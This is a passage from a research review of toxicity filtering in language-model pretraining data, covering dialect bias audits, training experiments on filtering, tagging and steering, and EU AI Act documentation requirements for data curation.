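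The 42% figure depends heavily on that program. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read texts that the program had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the program gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others above 0.9 were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

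Deas and colleagues also found better evidence that the list removed some real dialect. They ran a program that searches for grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he running", and every feature became rarer after filtering. But a text in the dialect doesn't always have a Black author. The readers thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognized the dialect. Most of those did not seem to have a human author, and some were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things.

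Deas and colleagues also found that the word list helped by removing many texts that the readers considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to imitate. The readers still judged 24.5% of the remaining texts to reinforce stereotypes, although they hardly agreed on which ones.

The researchers then tested 16 more recent filters for language, toxicity and quality. On web pages, 13 gave lower average scores to African American English than to White-aligned English, so they were more likely to remove it. The researchers compared scores rather than numbers of deleted documents, so the result doesn't show how much text each filter would remove. They also used texts that the dialect program had rated at 0.8 or higher, the range where their readers had recognized the dialect least often.

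Quality filtering may remove more writing in this dialect than toxicity filtering does. Deas and colleagues measured the dialect at 0.11% of documents in C4 without the word list and 0.07% with it. It made up about 0.03% of FineWeb but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the version selected for educational value. The program that detects the dialect makes errors that affect all these figures, but those errors alone probably don't explain the thirtyfold difference between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu.

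*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used what website owners wrote about themselves instead of guessing who they were from dialect. The researchers collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Six of the filters were for quality and four for English, but none were for toxicity. The researchers chose not to measure race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages.

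For most filters, Lucy and colleagues examined the tenth of pages with the lowest scores. A quality filter modeled on GPT-3's put 33% of home inspectors' pages in that group, over three times the average. Pages by people in lower-prestige occupations tended to score worse, though the relationship was weak. One English-language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed English with another language. Individuals' pages did better than organizations' pages, contrary to the researchers' expectations. These results are good evidence that filters favor some authors over others, but they can't be attributed to toxicity filters.

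Soldaini and colleagues checked Dolma's toxicity classifier for this kind of bias, which few developers report doing. They took comments from Reddit forums about particular countries, using only forums with more than 50,000 comments, and measured the share that the classifier marked as toxic. At every threshold, the difference between any two countries was below 5 percentage points, which they interpreted as little or no bias.

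That conclusion is too generous. The classifier removes only a small share of text at normal settings, so a gap of just under 5 percentage points could be large by comparison. If it flagged 4% of comments from one country and 8% from another, the second country would lose twice the share of its comments and the check would still pass. The check also assumes that people in a country's forum live there and that every forum is equally toxic, and Soldaini and colleagues call it a crude proxy. Because it compares countries, it can't detect bias against African American English within the United States.

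### Whether the models get worse

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* predicted that models trained on the filtered data would perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but did not train any models to test this. The same year, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One trained the model further on harmless comments. The other three steered its output or chose the least toxic of several attempts.

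Researchers measured how well detoxified language models predicted harmless tweets, using perplexity, which rises as prediction gets worse. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger steering widened the gap. With another method, perplexity on African American English was about three times that on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times at the strongest setting. A model at that setting would be too degraded to use, but the gap widened in the same direction with all the methods.

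Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare GPT-2's continuations of 100 tweets with those of models detoxified by four methods. The detoxified models did worse when the tweet was in African American English, most of all at staying on topic. Xu and colleagues blame the comments used to train the classifiers, because those that mention minority identities or contain dialect features are often labeled toxic. None of the four methods was a pretraining filter. The closest was extra training on harmless comments, the only method that crowdworkers did not rate as less fluent than GPT-2.

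*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on C4 with and without documents that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. Filtering raised the loss, a score that rises as prediction gets worse, on all the text tested. The increase was larger for African American English than for White-aligned English, and larger for marginalized ethnic groups than for European Americans.

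On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model predicted text about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. The filtered model did worse on text about women than on text about men. Text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict, and filtering worsened predictions of that text the most. The filter probably caused these gaps, since they were small or ran the other way before filtering.

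The filtering also had some benefit for speakers of African American English. When the researchers used tweets in the dialect as prompts, the average toxicity of the continuations, as judged by people, fell from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For White-aligned English it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The samples were too small to show which group benefited more. The strictly filtered model predicted the dialect less well but produced less abusive text for people who wrote in it, so it is incomplete to say that filtering simply harms minorities.

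The size of the harm today is uncertain. Both studies used small base models, and predicting a tweet is very different from answering a user's question. Post-training might narrow the gap, or the strict thresholds in these experiments might have exaggerated it.

### Better classifiers and separate thresholds

Much of the evidence above concerns the C4 word list, a crude tool from 2019, and developers can fairly reply that better filters do less damage. Dolma's classifier flagged transgender and cisgender people at similar rates, while the word list did not. Perspective had almost no gender gap in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, but it removed so little, partly because they counted only scores of 0.8 or more, that a large gap was not possible.

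*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested hate-speech classifiers built on large language models. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Most of that gap came from the choice of test sentences. Of GLM's 13 mistakes on statements about Black people, 8 involved slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed, and the test included such sentences for only some groups. When the researchers compared the same sentence with only the group changed, the gaps in false positives shrank towards zero.

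That result weakens the claim that these classifiers react to the mere mention of a group, but they would still flag everyday speech that includes a reclaimed slur. The same study found that, even after controlling for wording, the classifiers missed more hate against some groups than against others.

Word-list filters also remove less text by mistake if they use the proportion of profane words in a text, as the German filter in *From Data to Device* does. This helps short posts less than long articles, because a single word can be a large share of a short post.

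Another proposal is to set different thresholds for different groups. Hernández-Cano and colleagues already do this by language for Apertus, with a separate cutoff for each. This keeps the filter from removing far more Polish than French text when the classifier gives Polish higher scores, though equal removal rates don't guarantee equal error rates.

Setting separate thresholds for dialects would be harder than for languages. A program can usually tell Polish from French, but the one that Deas and colleagues checked was wrong more often than right when it labeled text as African American English. A more lenient threshold for text with that label would mostly benefit other text, including spam. Thresholds could also depend on who a text mentions, but hate speech mentions its targets too. A more lenient threshold for pages that mention gay people would keep more reports on same-sex marriage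 but also let through more abuse of gay people.

Developers can also save the documents they remove so that others can check for mistakes. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese dataset with 2.9 million documents with high toxicity scores in a separate subset from the 372 million kept for training. Every document has a toxicity score, so researchers can read a sample of the removals, count the harmless ones and try another threshold without reconstructing the filter.

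## Training experiments: models built with and without toxic text

The audits did not show how strongly toxic text in the data affects the finished model. Training experiments test this by building several models that differ only in their training data. Pretraining is expensive, so most of the models in these experiments have 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models. Researchers broadly agree that a base model writes less toxic text if it trained on less. They disagree about what happens after post-training, and some have found that removing toxic text from the training data makes a model harder to correct later.

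### What filtering does to a base model

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* compared four models with 1.4 billion parameters. One was trained on all of C4, and the other three only on C4 documents with a Perspective toxicity score of at most 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. All four trained for the same number of steps, so they processed the same amount of text. The table shows the share of prompts in Gehman and colleagues' test for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

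| Highest score allowed | C4 documents kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

The mildest filter achieved most of the reduction on harmless prompts. The strictest one removed a further 63% of C4 but added only 11 percentage points to that reduction. Even the mildest filter removed far more than the usual cutoff of 0.5 would. Only 0.6% of C4's documents reached that score, so about 96% of what the filter removed would not normally count as toxic. The experiment doesn't show what removing only that 0.6% would do.

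Human raters agreed that the filtered models' output was less toxic. But after strong filtering, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Once toxic output is rare, a further drop in the automatic score may only mean that the model mentions gay people less.

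Strict filtering also made the model worse at language in general. Its loss was about equal to that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a text-completion test, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. The F1 score of a toxicity classifier built on the model's internal representations fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73.

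Filtering the output worked better than any of these training filters, though it only helps if whoever runs the model leaves the filter on. The researchers had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and stop at the first one that a separate classifier rated as safe. This lowered the toxic share to 5% for harmless prompts and 31% for toxic ones. Adding the strictest training filter lowered these shares to 1% and 8%.

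Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested milder thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3, as part of a set of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model on a range of tasks before testing it. Stricter filtering reduced toxic output but made the models worse at identifying toxic text. It also hurt most kinds of question answering, even though the questions were unrelated to toxicity. A threshold of 0.95 removed 2% of the data and raised average performance by 0.2%. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% and lowered performance by 2.0%, and a threshold of 0.3 removed 39% and lowered it by 2.7%.

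A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data here, but only 0.6% of C4's documents reached that score in the earlier experiment. The reason is unclear, though Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without the word-list filter, and the two teams may have handled long documents differently. The same threshold can therefore remove very different shares of nominally the same dataset.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that question answering may have suffered because less data remained. But in their own experiments, a quality filter that kept 73% of C4 raised performance by 1.2%, which suggests that the choice of text matters as well as the amount. A toxicity filter also removes a lot besides abuse. Documents in C4 that scored high for toxicity were 2.5 times as long as average, and in the Pile, books were the most toxic source as well as one of the best written. Leaving out books, about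 7% of the Pile, reduced toxic output by 6.2% and question answering by 2.7%. Some of the damage from a toxicity filter may therefore come from removing books.

Removing the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores raised question answering by 1.7% and gave the best performance at identifying toxic text. This inverse filter suits a developer who wants to build a moderation tool. The least toxic pages might be unusually bland or repetitive, so the gain in question answering doesn't show that toxic text itself helps a model learn facts.

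A fairer test would compare a toxicity filter with the removal of an equal amount of harmless text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, did this with very small models that train in about 30 hours on one graphics chip. Their training set of 100 million words was meant to resemble what a child hears and reads, yet a classifier rated 3.12% of its sentences as toxic. Removing toxic sentences made the model slightly worse at language tests and less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences. Removing as many harmless sentences lowered performance by the same amount without the same reduction in bias, so at this scale the performance loss came from having less text, whereas the reduction in bias came from having less toxic text. The organizers of BabyLM, a competition for such models, have since released a detoxified version of the data, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and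 Goes Multilingual* (2026), which should make it easier for others to repeat the comparison.

### Filling the gap: rewriting, refusals and tags

Developers can also replace toxic text with something more useful. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several replacements on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They had an OpenAI model score sample web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then trained a classifier on those scores. They also had a second language model score the pages and kept the higher of each page's two scores, which favors recall over precision.

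Llama 3.1 rewrote pages with scores from 1 to 3 to include an explanation of the danger or the history. In one example, the original is a short factual caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The new version is a conversation in which a mother tells her child that lynchings were connected to racism. Its opening lines, at least, leave out the city and the year. This rewriting adds a moral frame, whereas Shao and colleagues tried to preserve each statement's meaning.

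Maini and colleagues turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then rewrote those conversations as articles, which they call moral education.

In the final step, the researchers inserted a tag for potentially unsafe content into unsafe passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of the text. The model learns to predict the tag near such content, and a procedure called SafeBeam uses these predictions when the model writes. At each step, SafeBeam considers several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

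To compare the steps, Maini and colleagues gave each model ordinary safety training, then a little extra training on mathematics problems, and measured the share of harmful requests it went along with. All the models did well straight after safety training, but the mathematics training undid much of its effect in the conventionally pretrained model.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
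|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model more compliant with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had seen no unsafe content and so had not learned how to respond to it. They may be right, but keeping only pages that score 0 is a much stricter rule than removing hate speech, because it can exclude an account of a lynching as well as a call for one.

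The later gains are also weak evidence about removal. Refusals and moral education are extra safety training given earlier than usual, and they resemble the behavior that scores well on the test. Tags, which helped most, label unsafe text but leave it in the data. When the researchers added tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, so tagging from the start of pretraining seems to matter.

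These tests covered requests for help with hacking, fraud, physical harm and other things, and harassment was only one of many categories. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still continue a racist joke. *Safety Pretraining* therefore can't show how much toxic wording any of the steps would prevent.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same materials to study timing. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before that point, each model saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, the base model that never saw the safety data was the least safe, and those that first saw it at 20% or 60% were the safest. With SafeBeam, introducing the data from the start worked best for the base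 models, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the marker means.

This result repeats the finding that safe-only data can backfire, but the two teams overlap heavily and used the same data and model design, so an independent group would need to replicate it. The start time also changed how much safety data each model received. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

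### Tags for toxic wording

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested tagging aimed directly at toxic language. The researchers split their training data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. About 4.1% of samples scored 0.5 or more. One method, MEDA, put a number such as "toxicity: 0.1" in front of many samples. The other, INST, used a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." Toxic samples got corresponding toxic labels. Both methods left some samples untagged so that the models also learned from ordinary text. At test time, the researchers put the non-toxic label in front of the user's prompt.

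They compared INST with a filter that replaced toxic samples with harmless ones. Averaged over four setups with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the filter lowered the chance of a toxic continuation by 17%, and INST lowered it by 61%. Most of INST's advantage disappeared without the label in the prompt. The reductions were similar in a model with 8.3 billion parameters, at 19.6% for the filter and 69.5% for INST.

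The researchers also tested how well the models detected toxicity, giving each one 32 examples and asking it to judge whether new posts were offensive, insulting or lewd. Models trained with the replacement filter did 2.5% better than unfiltered ones, although their training data contained no samples that Perspective scored as toxic. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that toxic sentences stand out to such a model because they are unlike the text it was trained on. In a separate test on a smaller model, removing toxic documents without replacing them reduced detection by 8%.

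That contrast fits the idea that some of the harm from filtering comes from losing data rather than from losing exposure to abuse. The comparison can't separate the two causes cleanly, because the second filter also worked on whole documents and removed a different share of the data. But it counts against any general rule that a model must read toxic text to recognize it.

Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that a user can also get toxic text by putting the toxic label in the prompt. Perspective supplied both the labels and the final scores, so its errors can go unnoticed.

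*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied a related idea to fine-tuning. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on toxic replies from a Reddit debating forum, with a prompt that openly asked for a mean or harassing answer. Four of the five prompts they tried led to less harassment after training than a comparison method. The model apparently learned to associate toxic behavior with the request for it, much as tagging in pretraining is meant to make a model associate toxic text with the tag.

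### Why rare concepts may be hard to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, go further and argue for adding toxic text to pretraining, then correcting the model afterwards. Their argument starts from how a neural network represents concepts. Each layer turns text into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept often corresponds to a direction in that space. Because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some directions overlap, and a change along one also shifts the others.

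To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, written as a vector of length 1. Its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j.

The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is therefore 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that lies on the same line as another. The measure uses the absolute value because two exactly opposite directions also interfere completely.

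Suppose three features share a flat plane and point at 0°, 20° and 100°. The first two have an entanglement of 0.94, because they almost coincide. The third is 80° from one line and 100° from the other, which gives 0.17, so a program could change it with little effect on the others. Spreading the three lines evenly would give each an entanglement of 0.5. In general, if N features share M dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot be lower than

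√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

The researchers then trained tiny transformers on artificial sequences from three sources, each with four distinct patterns. Each network had to represent 12 features in only four dimensions, so the lower limit on entanglement was 0.43. The researchers made one source rare, varied how much data it supplied, and trained ten models on each mixture. When the source was rarest, its features were much more entangled than the others. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the average of about 0.8.

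If toxicity behaves like the rare source, a model trained on clean text will store it in a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity would also damage those concepts. Training on more toxic examples should give toxicity a more separate direction. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it may not hold for real models. A network with 12 features and four dimensions is bound to be crowded, while a real one has thousands of dimensions and an unknown number of features.

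### Adding 4chan to a real model's training data

To test the idea on a real language model, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version used the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, which they treated as clean. As toxic data, they added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and sexist content. The 4chan share ran from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and they trained every version twice.

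The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data grew, at least up to 20%. They also got better at detecting toxic text as the share grew. General ability hardly changed. When the researchers held total training tokens constant, accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%.

The researchers next used probes to look for toxicity inside the models. A probe is a simple classifier that sorts texts using only a network's internal numbers. They used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups, and trained a separate probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. With 25% 4chan text in the training data, average accuracy was about one percentage point higher than without it, and more heads separated toxic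 from harmless text especially well.

This fits the toy model, but it doesn't measure entanglement, which is how far the toxicity direction overlaps with other concepts. An accurate probe shows only that toxic and harmless texts are easy to separate. Sam and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Safe and harmful text were easiest to separate in the models that had trained on tagged examples from the beginning.

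Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained without 4chan data and 11 for the model trained with it. The list for the model trained with 4chan data includes "stupid" and "demon", as well as "Jew" and "Jews", which are not toxic in themselves. If suppressing this direction also makes the model avoid mentioning Jews, it would repeat a familiar fault of toxicity filters, which can remove harmless text that mentions minority groups.

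### What happened after correction

Li and colleagues' main method of correction was activation steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it generates text. They applied it to 30 selected attention heads at three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful text and two kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on sample answers, while DPO, a preference training method, trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

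The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one given 10% 4chan text. Perspective's toxicity scores range from 0 to 100. RTP is Gehman and colleagues' set of prompts. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, and higher loss means less fluency.

| Correction | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, C4 only | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
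| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

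The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4-only model before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. With weak steering, its ToxiGen score was less than half the C4-only model's, at almost the same loss. Steered toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose with larger shares, though it stayed below that of the C4-only model.

Comparing the two models under strong steering is less fair, because the same setting raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the C4-only model. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the C4-only model under strong steering, since their losses are close (2.85 and 2.88). The 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly worse on RTP, at 14.3 against 13.3.

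The steering advantage therefore depends a good deal on the test. With lighter steering, the 4chan model still has a modest lead on RTP, scoring about 20 at a loss of 2.65, while the other model reaches that score at a loss of 2.72. Steering may work so much better on ToxiGen because the probes were trained on ToxiGen texts.

Preference training gives the most convincing result because the losses are nearly equal, the 4chan model is much less toxic on both tests, and developers routinely use this kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which is just as common, produced gains of only about two points.

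But the post-training in this experiment used general instruction and preference data, and it left the C4-only model almost as toxic as before. Commercial post-training includes many examples chosen for safety. Maini and colleagues found that their models behaved similarly immediately after such training, so stronger post-training might shrink the 4chan model's advantage.

Li and colleagues also tried an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 80% of the time against the C4-only model and 82% against the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The steered models differed by only 15 prompts out of 200, which could be due to chance, and the 4chan model had also lost more fluency.

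### The case for keeping toxic text

Most people never use a base model, so it makes sense to judge training data by how the model turns out after post-training. Post-training often suppresses toxic behavior without erasing the knowledge that produces it. If that knowledge will remain anyway, a developer may as well have the model represent it clearly enough to control. Li and colleagues' preference training results support this argument, as does the poor performance of safe-only data in *Safety Pretraining*.

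Other work suggests that filtering may hurt performance more as training budgets grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on raw and filtered versions of Common Crawl. Small models did better when trained on filtered text. Large models that trained for long enough did best on the unfiltered text, and even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order. The filters selected text by language and quality, and the tests measured prediction, so the results don't show whether keeping toxic text makes a model safer or easier to correct.

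Li and colleagues tested only one model size and one source of toxic text, 4chan, which is too little to support their claim of a "definitive answer" on whether developers should filter toxic data. The closest follow-up, by Sam and colleagues, tested a different treatment, and nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a much larger model.

The amounts of toxic text also differ greatly from those in ordinary datasets. The 4chan experiment goes from C4 alone, which is almost free of toxic text, to mixes with 5% and 10% 4chan text. A developer who removes hate speech from a web crawl might lower its share from 1% to 0.2%, and these experiments don't test how that change would affect later correction.

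Absolute amounts further complicate the comparison. The 10% model was trained on about two billion tokens of 4chan. A modern training set of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 30 billion tokens of toxic text if filtering left 0.2% of documents toxic and those documents were of average length. If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a clear concept of toxicity, a large filtered dataset may already contain plenty. If the share of toxic text matters more, as the toy model suggests, filtering could still make the concept harder to isolate.

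Not all 4chan posts are toxic. *Generative Data Refinement* used the same collection and tried to remove the abuse while keeping useful knowledge about the world. 4chan also has more slang, argument and back-and-forth conversation than C4. Any of these could have helped the model respond to prompts or preference training. To rule this out, Li and colleagues would have needed to train another version with the same amount of harmless forum text, which they did not do.

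Finally, all the scores came from Perspective, so steering might remove the slurs and leave coded hate that Perspective misses. Human raters could check for this, and they could also catch false alarms, which made up most of the high scores after strong filtering.

### The case for removal

Removing toxic text has the advantage of changing the model itself, while steering has to be applied every time the model runs. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering, and would then have the model that scored 49.5 on ToxiGen instead of the one that scored 41.4. Preference training does change the weights, but users can fine-tune them further, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can undo such corrections. They did not test whether their own corrections survived it. For a base model released to the public, their results favor the cleaner data.

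The main objection to filtering is that it makes a model worse at recognizing abuse and at other tasks. The evidence is strongest where filters removed a great deal of text and nothing replaced it. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the removed text, they saw no loss in detection and almost none on general benchmarks, even at 8.3 billion parameters. Developers who need to detect hate speech can also use a separate classifier instead of relying on the chatbot's judgment. Filtering still harms minority dialects and topics, and replacing the removed text with more standard English would not fix that.

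A model also may not need exposure to a subject in pretraining to behave well on it later. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data as a stand-in for unwanted knowledge. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and the researchers could still teach the filtered models how to behave when medical subjects came up. This challenges the exposure argument, although knowing how to respond to a medical question is different from noticing a veiled insult.

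*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) also filtered pretraining data, removing weapons-related knowledge to make open-weight models resist tampering. Its aim differs from that of toxicity filtering. A developer may want to keep all knowledge of weapon-making out of a model, but a useful model needs enough knowledge of hate speech to discuss it, translate it or help someone report it.

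In the C4 experiments, a base model trained on data from which a filter had removed 78% of documents still produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 17% of harmless prompts. Removing toxic text does not by itself make a model safe to deploy, and its benefits may be hard to see after good post-training. If a filter removes only a fraction of a percent of the data, the effect could be too small to measure.

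### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

The findings conflict less than a reader might expect from the papers' titles. In experiments by Welbl, Longpre, Li and their colleagues, toxic training text made base models more toxic and usually made them better at detecting toxicity. Researchers still disagree about how much of the added toxicity a developer can correct afterwards, and whether the correction lasts.

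To isolate the effect of toxic text, researchers would need to train several models on the same number of tokens and give them identical post-training, including safety examples. One model would use ordinary web text. Another would have its toxic documents replaced with harmless ones on similar subjects and in similar dialects. A third would get extra toxic forum posts, and a fourth the same amount of harmless forum posts. Other versions, with the toxic text either tagged or rewritten, would show whether a model can learn about abuse without learning to imitate it.

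The comparison between toxic and non-toxic forum posts is especially important. If both make the model easier to correct, the benefit comes from informal conversation, and developers can get it without training on abuse. If only the toxic posts help, Li and colleagues' explanation becomes much more likely.

Researchers should compare corrected models at equal fluency, have people from the targeted groups rate the output, and then retrain the models as an outside user might. Repeating this with models of 1 billion parameters and of 8 billion or more would show whether the effect grows or fades with size. Researchers should also vary the toxic share of the training data from about 0.1% to 5%, which covers the range in which most developers choose their filters.

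## What laws, codes and standards require developers to record

EU law requires AI developers to describe how they filter training data, but not to measure how much toxic text is left. China's standards set numerical limits, though for a much broader category of content that includes political dissent. California requires developers to publish a statement about data cleaning, but it need not mention toxic content. US federal guidance on the subject is voluntary.

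### The EU's records and who can read them

*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that put a model capable of many kinds of task on the market. It requires them to keep technical documentation for national regulators and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model and publish a summary of the training content.

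*Annex XI*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the technical documentation must contain. Two items could cover toxic text: "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)" and measures "to detect the unsuitability of data sources". The annex doesn't mention hate or toxicity, or explain what makes a source unsuitable.

A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives more detail, and providers can follow it to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter, Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, includes a Model Documentation Form. The table lists the parts of the form and of the public summary that most directly concern toxic text.

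| Record | What the provider describes | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Form: data curation | How it cleaned and processed the data | Authorities on request, and companies building on the model |
| Form: unsuitable sources | Any methods for detecting them | Authorities on request |
| Form: identifiable biases | Any methods for addressing them | Authorities on request |
| Public summary, section 3.2 | Measures to avoid or remove illegal content | Everyone |

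The field on unsuitable sources comes closest to covering hate speech. Its examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data that the provider may not lawfully process. The list is open-ended, so a provider could add racist forums but is not required to. The field covers detection methods "if any", so a provider can also report that it used none.

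Toxic text often appears on suitable sites. In the earlier example, the demeaning sentences about Muslims were in readers' comments on a newspaper's report about plans for a mosque, and few people would call the newspaper an unsuitable source. A filter that removed those comments would belong under data curation, where the form's example of filtering is the removal of advertisements.

A provider can fill in all these fields without reporting a threshold, an error rate or the amount of text removed. The form recommends 400 words on unsuitable sources and 300 on curation, which leaves room for such figures.

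The AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose when it asks for parts of the form, and can request only what it strictly needs. Recipients must keep the answers confidential. Providers that sign the code keep old versions of the documentation for 10 years after the model's release, so an investigator could check what a company wrote about its filters at the time.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform companies that build on the model, unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. They can keep the training data secret and have to give the public only a copyright policy and the summary.

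### "Removal of illegal content" in the public summary

Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Section 3.2, "Removal of illegal content", covers measures "to avoid or remove illegal content under Union law" and gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples. The section has one field to fill in, "General description of measures taken", which a provider could reasonably answer in a sentence or two.

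The instructions call such measures "advisable" if the data is likely to contain illegal material. They name child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorized use of protected works, but not hate speech. They also exclude data selection meant to improve the model's abilities. That exclusion probably covers the educational-quality filters that Apertus relied on for much of its English text, even if those filters also removed some hateful pages.

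A provider that filters abusive but lawful content can describe the filtering in section 3.3, which is optional. The rest of the summary contains only indirect evidence of it. Providers report the size of their text data after filtering in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A provider could easily remove a third of its data and still tick the same box as if it had removed nothing.

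The list of websites is a little more useful. Providers must name the largest 10% of the domains they scraped themselves, measured by amount of content. Smaller companies must name the largest 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A reader could search this list for a large forum known for racist posts, but a small hate site would probably not be on it. The list also excludes pages that came from Common Crawl, which providers report as a public dataset. Providers that used only part of Common Crawl must indicate their general approach to selecting that part.

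The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and must explain any gaps left by information they can't recover. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include evaluating models and restricting access to them, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

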